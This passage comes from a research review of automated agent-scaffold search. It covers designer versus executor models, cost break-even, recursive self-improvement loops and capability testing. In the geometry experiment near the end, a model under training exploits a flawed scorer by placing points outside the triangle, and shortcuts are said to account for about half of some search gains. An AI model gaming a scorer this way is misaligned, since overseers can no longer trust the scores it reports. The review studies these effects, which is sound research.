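The best searches roughly matched the best ready-made scaffold on three of the four sets. They led by two points on OfficeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, which is less than the differences Ursekar and colleagues treat as measurable. On Terminal-Bench, the best scaffold found by search failed 29% less often than the starting scaffold but still finished about 15 points behind OpenCode. The median search trailed the best ready-made scaffold on all four sets.

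These comparisons take the best result in each column after the fact, which makes both sides look better than they would in practice. A developer would have to choose a scaffold before seeing the final scores, and the scores visible during these searches were usually too high. Each search was also limited to the equivalent of four full passes through its practice tasks and four through its validation tasks, so more search might have closed some of the gap on Terminal-Bench.

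Ursekar and colleagues chose weak starting scaffolds so that differences between designers would show. Their benchmark therefore measures how much of an engineer's work a search can reproduce. Improving a mature scaffold is a different problem, and they note that their tasks do not systematically vary how mature the starting scaffold is.

Xu's results are similar. On held-out tasks from the five original benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.6% in the scaffolds it had designed for itself and 59.6% in Codex, while GLM-5.3 scored 59.0% in its own design and 58.9% in Claude Code. The self-designed scaffolds therefore beat the 49-line scaffold by about five points, but beat the commercial products by only about one point or less.

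Lee and colleagues started their search on Terminal-Bench 2 from two open designs, including Terminus-KIRA, a strong scaffold that solved 74.7% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The scaffold the search found solved 76.4%, a gain of one or two tasks out of 89. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it solved 37.6%, compared with 33.7% for Terminus-KIRA and 35.5% for Goose, the best hand-made scaffold on the leaderboard. The search used the same 89 tasks that produced the final scores, so these small leads may partly reflect overfitting.

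A search that only matches a product like Codex is still useful to someone whose tasks have no good ready-made scaffold, because it replaces months of engineering. For someone who already has a good scaffold, the evidence that search helps further comes mainly from *TransHarness*, where it improved the companies' own scaffolds by an average of four points.

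## Do stronger models make better designers, and is it worth searching again?

Even if designs go out of date, defenders of agent design search can argue that the search procedure remains useful. Whenever a better model comes out, a developer can make it the designer and search again. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Self-Harness* that people can't keep redesigning scaffolds by hand, because new models arrive quickly and each behaves and fails differently.

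This reply assumes that better models propose better changes as designers, and that they still benefit from such changes when they do the tasks as executors. A model could have one of these abilities without the other.

### Designing and benefiting, measured separately

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu et al., 2026) measured the two abilities separately on SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (which tests the use of real online tools) and SkillsBench (which tests work with written procedures in many fields). Agents worked through a stream of tasks in batches, and a designer revised the scaffold after each batch. The designer could edit only text, mainly "skills", which are written procedures that an agent loads when it needs them.

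Seven models were each tested as designer for the same three executors. On each benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst designers differed by at most 3.1 points, and the ranking changed from one benchmark to the next. Qwen3-235B ranked first on SWE-bench Verified, with a gain of 8.2 points, and last on MCP-Atlas, with 0.6. On SkillsBench, the smallest designer, Qwen3.5-9B, ranked first with a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. In one SkillsBench task, Opus 4.6 failed as executor because it left some data unfiltered. It succeeded with a skill written by either Qwen3.5-9B or Opus itself, and the two skills prescribed the same steps.

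The researchers conclude that a model's strength hardly affects how good a designer it is. However, the differences between designers were small partly because the gains were small. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-235B gained 1.5 points, and the best designer gained more than twice that. The scores also cover the whole stream, including early tasks that the agents attempted before the designer had changed much, which makes the designers look more alike.

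The executors differed much more. The table shows each model's score before any changes and, in brackets, its largest gain with any of three designers.

| Executor | SkillsBench | MCP-Atlas | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.6 (+5.8) | 61.0 (+3.6) | 74.2 (+2.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.4 (+3.5) | 54.0 (+3.2) | 73.2 (+2.8) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.8 (+15.1) | 42.4 (+3.6) | 66.0 (+2.4) |
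| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 (+7.0) | 28.0 (+7.0) | 26.2 (+15.8) |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.7 (+1.1) | 25.0 (+4.3) | 20.7 (+19.3) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 (+5.8) | 3.6 (+1.0) | 3.6 (+4.4) |

On each benchmark, a mid-strength model gained the most. Qwen3-32B, the weakest, had the most failures to fix but often didn't use the help it was given. It loaded a skill in 25% of its SkillsBench runs, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. When it did load skills, it followed them 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6.

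Lin and colleagues attribute the strongest models' smaller gains to limited room for improvement. This fits the MCP-Atlas results well: Opus 4.6 gained about half as many points as GPT-OSS-120B, but failures fell by 9% to 10% for both. On SWE-bench Verified, failures fell by 10% for Opus and 24% for Qwen3-235B, so the scaffold itself also helped Opus less there. But neither benchmark shows any sign of a decline in benefit from Haiku to Opus, although Opus is much stronger.

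### When the designer can change the code

Designers differ much more when they can rewrite all of the scaffold's code, as they can in *HarnessOpt-Bench* by Ursekar and colleagues. The paper compares successive GPT and Claude Opus releases as designers, with the same executor, on OfficeQA, the questions about office documents. Over five GPT releases, the share of failures removed rose every time, from 3% to 49%. Over five Claude Opus releases, it ranged from 37% to 59% and sometimes fell from one release to the next.

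The next table shows the share of failures removed by five current designers. Each range covers two coding tools in which the designer worked.

| Designer | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59 to 63% | 41 to 48% | 18 to 29% |
| Kimi K3 | 41 to 59% | 16 to 23% | 12 to 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51 to 53% | 7 to 15% | 10 to 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29 to 49% | 3 to 9% | 12 to 13% |
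| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7 to 14% | −3 to 2% | 1 to 4% |

Changing the designer shifted the result by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 8 for changing the coding tool. The better designers tended to try changing more parts of the scaffold, such as its tools, time limits and way of extracting answers. Designers that spent more of their effort reading the results of test runs did no better.

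The results probably differ from those of Lin and colleagues because the designers had different tasks. A 9-billion-parameter model can write a sensible procedure after seeing some failures, but rewriting an agent's control code and deciding which versions justify a resource-intensive test are harder. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Ursekar and colleagues also did not limit the designers' reasoning, so the best designers may have used more computation.

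*Evo-Bench* (2026) varied the executor as well. Two designers, Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2, each improved a simple scaffold for three executors, one of which was GLM-5.2.

| Executor | Simple scaffold | Designed by Qwen3.7-Max | Designed by GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9 | 27.9 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.7 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 48.4 |

The gains in points shrank as the executor got stronger. But with GLM-5.2 as designer, each executor gained between 17% and 20% of the points it had been missing, so the gains shrank mostly because stronger executors started with higher scores. The choice of designer mattered most for the strongest executor, GLM-5.2. On the benchmark's general tasks, Qwen3.7-Max's scaffold cut GLM-5.2's score from 73.4 to 46.9, while GLM-5.2's own scaffold raised it to 80.3. Perhaps a model can identify its own mistakes better than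 another model can, but this is one result from one benchmark.

Some improvements to the search procedure also seem to help when the designer model changes. *Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization* (2026) compares its own search method with a simpler one on SWE-bench Verified, with Qwen3.5-Plus as executor. Its method did better with all five designers, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, when each search could test eight scaffolds.

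### Strong designers for a small model

The largest gains come from using a strong designer for a weak executor. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had eight models design scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The tasks were 3,900 questions about what people in a story or scene know, believe or want. Each designer could test its scaffold on a sample of 195 questions any number of times.

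GPT-5.4-mini answered 48.8% of questions correctly without a scaffold and an average of 76.3% over 57 runs with one. It designed its own scaffold in six of those runs, and excluding them raises the average to about 77.3%. The table gives the average score for each designer.

| Designer | GPT-5.4-mini's score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra-high effort | 85.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3 |
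| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high effort | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, medium effort | 79.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low effort | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 68.1 |
| Codex 5.3 | 67.5 |
| Grok 0.1 | 56.3 |

Thinking longer made Opus 4.7 a better designer, but testing a scaffold more often on the practice questions did not improve final scores. GPT-5.4-mini achieved half of GPT-5.5's gain when it designed its own scaffold. GPT-5.4-mini scored 93.9% with a scaffold that people had written for such questions, and none of the designers' scaffolds matched that result.

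Many of the best scaffolds answered questions in ordinary code instead of passing them to the small model. In two of GPT-5.5's scaffolds, code answered 98% to 99% of the questions and scored over 90%. One of Opus 4.7's scaffolds did almost everything in code. Scaffolds that answered more questions in code tended to score higher. On BigToM, whose questions come from templates, code answered about 94% on average. The result therefore partly measures how well GPT-5.5 and Opus can write a program for these benchmarks, and it may not carry over to questions with less regular wording.

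A stronger executor gained less from scaffolds. Five designers also built scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 76.1% without one. It gained 11.0 points on average, compared with 26.2 for GPT-5.4-mini with the same designers and coding tool. Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM, where it scored 49% without a scaffold, and its average gain on the other three benchmarks was about one point. Gemini did worse with a scaffold than without one in 9 of the 20 designer-benchmark pairs, while GPT-5.4-mini never did.

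These scaffolds can save a company a lot of money because it pays for a strong model only once, to write the scaffold, then runs a small model, or just code, on every question. The average scaffolded run also beat GPT-5.4, the larger model in the same family, which scored 61.9% without a scaffold. But Qian and colleagues did not test whether GPT-5.5 could raise its own score by writing a scaffold for itself, so the study doesn't show that design search improves the best available model. Showing that would require using the same strong model as both designer and executor.

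### Models that redesign their own scaffolds

Self-Harness, one of the published methods that other researchers have used for comparison, has a model redesign the scaffold it runs in. Each round has three steps:

1. The model attempts a set of practice tasks, and the system groups its failures by cause.
2. The same model proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure.
3. The system tests each edit on the practice tasks and on a second set that the designer never sees. It keeps an edit if the score rises on at least one set and falls on neither.

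Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models, starting from a minimal scaffold. The table shows percentage success rates over both sets of tasks.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 48.6 → 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 22.5 → 52.2 |
| GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 52.0 → 55.5 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

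The models made different changes. MiniMax M2.5 added a warning after 50 tool messages and instructions to create the required output file early. Qwen3.5 added an instruction not to repeat a failed command unchanged. GLM-5 made its settings persist from one command to the next.

All nine scores rose on both sets of tasks, but the rule for accepting edits made this likely. The researchers call the second set held-out, but they used it to help decide which edits to keep and had no third set for a final test. Luck could account for much of a gain of three or four points, though not a gain of 40. In *VERSE*, Wang and colleagues tried their own version of Self-Harness with separate test tasks, and it lowered the score from 34.0% to 29.6%. However, their designer and executor were different models, so they did not test how well a model can redesign its own scaffold.

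Xu did keep separate test tasks, on which GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained roughly five points. Of the weaker models from the same families, GLM-5.3-Flash gained only 1.9 points, which may be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2.

Luna's weakness was in designing scaffolds. It could still benefit from a good one, since Codex raised its score by 8.3 points. As a designer, Luna shortened the record of its own work to save space and in doing so deleted users' requests. Its runs then became longer because it lacked the information it needed. Luna attributed the longer runs to useless repetition and shortened the record further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over several rounds. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%. The procedure accepted any scaffold that ran without crashing, so comparing scores before accepting each change might have prevented the loss.

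### A designer that revises its own methods

If a model can improve an executor's scaffold, it might also improve its own prompts and tools as a designer. In *VERSE*, Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as designer and Qwen3.8-27B as executor. They started from Meta-Harness and let the designer revise its own prompts, skills, tools, hooks and notes between rounds. In some searches, the designer could also try a draft edit on a practice task before submitting it. The scores are for 108 held-out software issues.

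| Search | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting scaffold) | 34.0 |
| Fixed designer, no trial runs | 39.2 |
| Self-revising designer, no trial runs | 31.8 |
| Fixed designer, with trial runs | 39.8 |
| Self-revising designer, with trial runs | 41.1 |

Without trial runs, none of the self-revising designer's scaffolds beat the starting one on the validation tasks, so the 31.8% is a second measurement of the starting scaffold, and its difference from 34.0% is probably noise. The fixed designer, also without trial runs, gained five points. With trial runs, the self-revising designer did best, but it led the fixed designer with trial runs by only 1.2 points, based on one search each.

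Trial runs could matter because designers are often wrong about their own edits. In 18 searches, the designers predicted which failed tasks each edit would fix, but only about one in ten of the tasks they named succeeded in the next round. The edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134. A designer that records lessons from such edits without checking them may learn the wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for trial runs. Suppose a failure has two possible causes, each needing a different repair. The "overlap" of a piece of evidence is 1 if both causes would produce it equally often, and 0 if it identifies the cause. With the best possible use of the evidence, the chance of choosing the wrong repair is at most half the product of all the overlaps. For example, if both causes are equally likely and the existing records have an overlap of 0.8, rereading the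 records can't reduce the chance of error below 16%, however capable the designer is. Adding three trial runs with an overlap of 0.5 each can reduce it to 5% or less.

The benefit of self-revision is less certain. Wang and colleagues added a larger set of diagnosis and testing tools to four search methods, first with a fixed designer and then with a self-revising one. On the Python issues, the four methods alone averaged 33.9%, no better than the starting scaffold. They averaged 37.9% with the tools and 37.0% with the tools and self-revision. On newer issues in five programming languages, the corresponding averages were 27.9%, 30.7% and 34.0%. The tools raised the average on both sets, but adding self-revision raised it only on the second, where it still lowered the scores of two of the four methods.

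### When a new search pays for itself

A search that works may still not be worth its cost. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) calculated how many questions a searched design must answer before its cost per correct answer, including the cost of the search, falls below that of a hand-made design. On two of their four datasets, it took about 15,000 questions. On the other two, the searched designs never became cheaper per correct answer, because they cost more per question and their extra correct answers did not make up for it.

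Even those two successes occurred only when the designer wrote each new design without using its earlier ones. When it was given all of them, as in Hu and colleagues' original method, its designs were less accurate on average (52.2% against 55.9%) and cost more to run.

Cost per correct answer is a poor measure when a failure is expensive, since a user may happily pay more for each success. An example with invented figures can take this into account:

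- A search costs $600.
- The new scaffold raises the success rate by 4 percentage points, and each extra success is worth $2, so the gain per task is 8 cents.
- The scaffold costs an extra 2 cents per task to run.
- The user has 5,000 tasks a month.

The scaffold then earns 6 cents per task, or $300 a month, and pays for the search after two months. In general, the number of months to break even is the search cost ÷ (tasks per month × (gain per task − extra running cost per task)).

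If the user switches to a new model before then, the search loses money unless the scaffold also helps the new model. The table shows the yearly result if the user searches again for every new model. The last column assumes that starting from the old design gives the same gain with a third as much searching, at a cost of $200.

| Months between models | Searches per year | Yearly result, $600 searches | Yearly result, $200 searches |
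|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | +$3,000 | +$3,400 |
| 6 | 2 | +$2,400 | +$3,200 |
| 3 | 4 | +$1,200 | +$2,800 |
| 2 | 6 | $0 | +$2,400 |
| 1 | 12 | −$3,600 | +$1,200 |

Faster releases matter much less to a large user. At 50,000 tasks a month, the $600 search would pay for itself in about six days. A small user can skip some releases or keep the old scaffold for a while.

The last column may be too optimistic. If the shorter search achieved only half the gain, the scaffold would earn 2 cents per task instead of 6, and a $200 search would take two months to pay off. In *VERSE*, two more rounds of search on an old design helped one new model but not another. A new search is also worth less if the old design still works. If the old design still gives half the gain at the same running cost, the new search adds only 4 cents per task, and its $600 cost takes three months to recover.

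The prices in the example are realistic. Xu's five-round searches cost from $23 with GLM-5.3-Flash to $650 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Continuing from the finished designs for two more rounds on a new kind of task cost $5 with GLM-5.3-Flash and $161 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These shorter searches kept the same model, so they show how much a shorter search saves but not whether it would be enough after a change of model. More than 90% of the cost came from running the agent on practice tasks, so a cheaper designer would have saved little.

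Testing also costs money. Xu spent about $2,000 on all the searches and $9,000 on evaluating the resulting scaffolds and the ones they were compared with. A user wouldn't need to test so thoroughly, but would need some held-out tests to know whether the new scaffold was better.

The extra running cost can also be easy to miss. Xu's three searches with GPT-5.6 Sol produced scaffolds with nearly the same accuracy and used similar numbers of input tokens, but one search cost $203 and the others $624 and $650. The provider charges much less for text it has already processed, but the scaffolds in the two expensive searches changed earlier parts of the conversation before every call, so most of the text lost the discount. A user of those scaffolds would keep paying the higher price on every task after the search ended.

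The result also depends on which scaffold the user would otherwise run. Xu's searched scaffold for GPT-5.6 Sol beat Codex by only about one point. In the example, one point is worth 2 cents per task, which equals the extra running cost, so a Codex user would never recover the cost of the search.

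## What does this imply for AI that improves AI?

Agent design search is one way for AI to improve AI without training a new model. In 2024, Hu and colleagues argued that it "may prove to be the fastest path to developing powerful agents". They expected that many useful building blocks were still undiscovered, and that even after finding them all, people would need a long time to combine them well for every application. A designer that writes ordinary program code can in principle express any agent.

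In 2019, Clune, one of the three researchers, had proposed the broader idea of "AI-generating algorithms", which would learn to produce general AI by finding network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments for themselves. These all shape what a model learns, whereas a new scaffold leaves the model's weights unchanged. Agent design search can therefore drive lasting progress only if its gains build on one another or reach the next model in some other way.

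### What a self-reinforcing loop would need

A search that improves an agent once is not yet a loop. For the gains to feed on themselves, three conditions have to hold:

- The gains add up across rounds, which a few searches have achieved on held-out tasks, though later rounds sometimes undid part of the progress.
- The gains survive a change of model, which old designs have done only in part, so developers would have to search again or train the gain into the new model.
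- The improved agent is also a better designer, which very few studies have tested properly.

Progress speeds up only if each round adds more than the one before. If the first round adds 5 points and every later round adds 60% as much as the previous one, the total gain can never exceed 5 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 12.5 points. If each round instead added 110% as much as the previous one, the gains would keep growing until something else stopped them. A better designer raises the ratio of each gain to the last, but that ratio falls as the easy improvements run out.

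Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that a frozen model eventually limits how much an agent can gain by improving its own scaffold. They assume that for any set of weights W there is a ceiling V*(W), the best quality the model can reach in any scaffold it could build. If an agent starts at quality V₀, its total later gains can't exceed V*(W) − V₀, so each new gain must eventually shrink towards zero. Exceeding that ceiling requires changing the model itself.

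The proof is only a few lines long, and its result depends on the assumption that a ceiling exists. The proof doesn't estimate how high the ceiling is, so a loop could accelerate for some time below it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that holds the model fixed while adding scaffold features one at a time, but they have not run it.

### Is the improved agent a better designer?

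*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claim that the procedure for making improvements got better, and 23 of those report a related comparison. Only four let an earlier and a later version of the designer improve the same starting system on a matched budget. The later version did better in three of them, and the fourth had a mixed result.

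Comparing designers on the same starting system matters because some systems are easier to improve than others. Chen and colleagues give an example in which any designer gains 0.1 from system A and 0.8 from system B. If the old designer worked on A and the new one on B, the new one would look far better without being better. A better designer can also look worse, because its predecessor may have already made the easy improvements.

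One of the four proper tests comes from a system called MetaRSI. The original designer added 4.9 points to a copy of a released system, and the updated designer added 7.2 points, or 47% more, to an identical copy. In a real loop, however, the updated designer would start from a system that had already improved. If that made its gains 32% smaller, its advantage would disappear and progress would be steady instead of accelerating. Chen and colleagues list MetaRSI among systems that modify data and training pipelines, so the result may not carry over to scaffolds.

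*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a more direct test for scaffolds. One agent does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target score or improving another agent's scaffold, and a second agent rewrites the first agent's code. Each version gets the same dollar budget, and a rewrite replaces the current version only if it scores higher on data that the research agent never sees. The models stayed fixed, with Claude Opus 4.7 proposing the rewrites and Gemini 3 Flash doing the research tasks.

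In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues see this as a sustained trend. But Chen and colleagues calculated that a loop trying 99 rewrites would accept 4.2 on average even if none were any better and only luck separated their scores. AIDE² accepted an average of 4.3 across three runs (seven in this one, four and two in the others). The calculation assumes independent errors, which real searches don't have, but it still means that a string of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress.

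The held-out tests are much better evidence. On four benchmarks not used in the search, the final agent matched or beat the company's own research agent, which people had developed over two years. But the gains did not always accumulate. The version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks, which covered machine-learning competitions and weather forecasting.

The final agent chose between several strategies instead of always refining its best attempt, and it gave the model short summaries instead of the full history. On two benchmarks, the summaries made prompts about 50 times shorter, which left more of the budget for further attempts. These are ordinary engineering improvements, and they are valuable because the budget is fixed.

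Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether the agent had also become a better designer. They had both the version from step 47 and the original human-built agent try to improve the step-47 version, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final score was 0.780 with the self-improved designer and 0.782 with the human-built one. The self-improved designer got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, but the researchers consider three runs too few to establish a difference. The search had thus produced a designer with no obvious disadvantage against the human-built one, but not one that clearly speeds up further improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that the best agent at a given moment may not be the one that produces the strongest successors.

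### More freedom to rewrite can make things worse

In *ModularRSI*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that a loop improved more slowly when it had more of its own code to change. They divided a scaffold for command-line work into five parts, such as tool use and the handling of long histories. An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview compared its successful and failed runs and edited one part at a time, always starting from the original scaffold. A final round combined the five improved parts. The 120 practice tasks came from outside the benchmarks used for testing.

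| Scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 47.6 |
| One part improved (range over the five) | 49.4 to 50.6 |
| All five improved separately, then combined | 52.4 |
| All five improved together | 44.2 |
| Whole scaffold rewritten freely | 46.4 |

The last two versions had the same search budget as the combined one, but both scored below the original. Each version made 267 attempts, three at each of 89 tasks. The free rewrite had only three fewer successes than the original, which could easily be chance, while the combined scaffold had 13 more. Wu and colleagues think that broad edits make it harder to tell which change caused a success or a failure.

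The five separate gains add up to 11.6 points, but the combined scaffold gained only 4.9. The parts presumably fixed some of the same failures or interfered with one another. If gains from successive rounds combine as poorly as these did, adding up the results of separate experiments would greatly overstate what a long loop can achieve.

The unchanged scaffold also raised GLM-5.2's score by 2.3 points and MiniMax-2.5's by 3.4. These effects are small but positive, like most others from old designs. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the improved agent was better at editing scaffolds.

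### Helping to build the next model

A design that goes out of date can still have a lasting effect if it speeds up the research that produces the next model. Li and colleagues describe a scaffold, found by search, that can help with such work. It prompted the agent after every five saved changes to check whether it had stopped making progress. On one task, the agent then rewrote its Python program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

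That is useful engineering, but new ideas were rare. When Li and colleagues reviewed the best solutions from seven models on 36 AI research and development tasks, only 3 of 252 used an approach that went clearly beyond established ones. They tested the models in an ordinary scaffold, so searching for a scaffold that encourages originality might produce more new ideas.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers are mostly self-reported. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites a speed-up of about fourfold from Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model and about twofold from its own work. Both estimates come with strong cautions. In METR's *Notes*, Kwa argues that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merge each day implies a more than twofold speed-up from coding agents, under standard economic assumptions. All of these figures compare working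 with AI to working without it, so they combine the effects of the model and the scaffold, which nobody has separated.

The scaffold's share of the speedup could be modest even if the total speedup is large. Suppose agents do half of the work on a project and a better scaffold makes them 20% faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 92% as long, so a year's work takes eleven months. Even infinitely fast agents would only halve the total time, because they wouldn't speed up the other half, which might include waiting for large training runs.

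### Moving a gain into the weights

Runs made inside a good scaffold can also become training data. A model trained on them can absorb the scaffold's benefit and keep it without needing the scaffold. Small models have already learned this way to work without scaffolds found by search. A laboratory could repeat this with each model by searching for a design, training the model on the design's successful runs, and searching again with the trained model.

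*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines these steps in one process. A single model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, solves tasks and edits parts of its own scaffold. Reinforcement learning rewards an edit to the prompt or memory only if the solution that follows is good. After each phase, a program tests the most promising edits and keeps the best one for the next.

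On a task of identifying diseases from symptom descriptions, Qwen3-8B scored 59.4% with five examples in its prompt and 87.0% in the final scaffold. That is about the same as the 86.8% that Meta-Harness reached with GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times larger. But this result is mainly about scaffolds. Luo and colleagues describe the final test as measuring "harness-mediated classification", and they chose between scaffolds by running them with the original, untrained Qwen3-8B.

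The effect of training is easier to see in the geometry experiment, where the task was to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. When the system edited only the scaffold and the weights stayed frozen, the best valid score levelled off at 0.0219. With training as well, it reached 0.0361, which is 65% higher.

It is less clear that a gain moved from the scaffold into the weights. The model was trained on the same problem it was scored on, so it may have just learned to solve that problem, and the comparison appears to be one run of each kind. Testing the trained model without its scaffold would give better evidence. Tian and colleagues ran this test in their earlier experiments and found that training replaced the scaffold's gain on travel planning but not on web navigation.

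The geometry experiment also showed that training can reward a model for exploiting a flawed scorer. The first scoring program didn't check whether the points were inside the triangle. The model put them far outside and scored 0.027, although a correct check gave it zero. The system added the missing check after detecting a disagreement with a trusted outside scorer. Without that scorer, training would have kept rewarding these invalid solutions. Shortcuts accounted for about half of the gain in the searches that Ding and colleagues audited, and they are much harder to remove from a model's weights than from a scaffold's code.

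It is unclear how much such training helps a new, larger model. A laboratory can reuse the recorded runs, but a stronger model may already outperform them. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) mentions a related approach in which several models work together and then train on the results. In both cases, the gain lasts only if the combined system does something that the next model can't already do alone.

### Reaching an ability sooner

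Even a design that has no lasting benefit can give people an ability before a model has it unaided. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured the size of such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation developers would have needed to get the same improvement. For example, if each doubling of training computation adds 4 points to a benchmark score and a scaffold adds 10, the scaffold is worth 2.5 doublings, a compute-equivalent gain of 2^2.5, or about 5.7.

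Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold increase. When a technique needed fine-tuning, that typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same work's estimate of about tenfold for LATS, a scaffold that searches through a tree of possible actions.

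These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from published results on models from 2023 and earlier. They also cover fine-tuning and generated training data as well as scaffolds. The measure depends on the benchmark too. If doubling the training computation added only 2 points in the example, the same scaffold would be equivalent to 32 (2⁵) times as much computation, without being any more useful. Laboratories also now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning, so "more training" can refer to different kinds of training.

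Gundlach and colleagues' more recent estimate uses the price of running an agent instead. If that price falls tenfold a year at a given level of performance, a scaffold that makes an agent k times cheaper at equal accuracy is worth log₁₀(k) years of progress, or two years in their most extreme case. More typical savings are worth much less. For example, OpenCode's saving of nearly 40% in input tokens per solved bug with DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be worth two and a half months if the price of running the agent fell by the same proportion.

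A lead of a few months can matter a lot to a company racing its competitors or to someone defending against a new kind of attack. It matters most if the agent produces something lasting in that time, such as research or training data. Otherwise the scaffold makes an ability available sooner but doesn't raise the level that AI eventually reaches.

### Does most progress come from training?

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the methods of modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. On this view, scaffolds affect how much of a model's ability people can use, but not how much ability the model has. This is close to the idea that the weights set a ceiling.

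Pachocki's evidence is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Base models are therefore improving quickly even without a scaffold. A developer who searches again with every new model probably has less time to recover the cost of each search.

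The figures don't show how much scaffolds contribute, because pretraining loss leaves them out. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

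Both results count against the idea that pretraining explains everything, but they do little to support the case for scaffolds. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, so the sceptics can count it as training. It is also how models learned to deliberate without a scaffold making them do so.

The recent acceleration is also not good evidence that AI is already improving AI in a loop. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user offers a more ordinary explanation, arguing that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. If so, a burst of fast progress would follow even if agents had contributed nothing. The published loss figures don't show whether AI agents caused the speed-up, let alone whether better scaffolds for those agents did.

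A fair test would need a laboratory to change the scaffold its researchers' agents use while keeping the model the same, then measure how much research gets done. Without such a test, the argument that training matters more than scaffold search rests mainly on the size of benchmark gains. A new generation of models often adds ten points or more, while new searches on strong models have mostly added two to five points over their starting scaffolds. But training and search also depend on each other, since a laboratory can use a searched scaffold to produce training data, and a better model runs scaffolds better and often designs better ones.

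### What a capability test can miss

A capability test is meant to find out what a model can do, but it always measures the model in some scaffold, so it understates the model's ability if people can find a better one. In the notation used earlier, the test gives S(model, plain scaffold), while the quantity of interest is the highest S(model, scaffold) that anyone could reach with the resources they have. For a safety test of a particular model, a better scaffold matters just as much even if it would be useless for the next model.

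The error can be large. On the share-trading problems described earlier, GPT-5 scored almost 40 points higher with the experts' scaffold than with a vote of five, and a tester who relied on the automatic methods would have missed most of that gain. On Terminal-Bench, one executor solved more than twice as many tasks in OpenCode, a publicly available scaffold, as in a small untuned one.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest matching the scaffold to the purpose of the test. To find out how a model will perform in normal use, testers should use the scaffold that people will run. To find its maximum ability, they should try several scaffolds and take the best result. The evidence on repeated sampling suggests they should also give the model several attempts and a high reasoning effort, since these often help as much as a search and need no design work. Allowing several attempts matters especially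 in tests of hacking, because an attacker can usually tell when an attack has worked.

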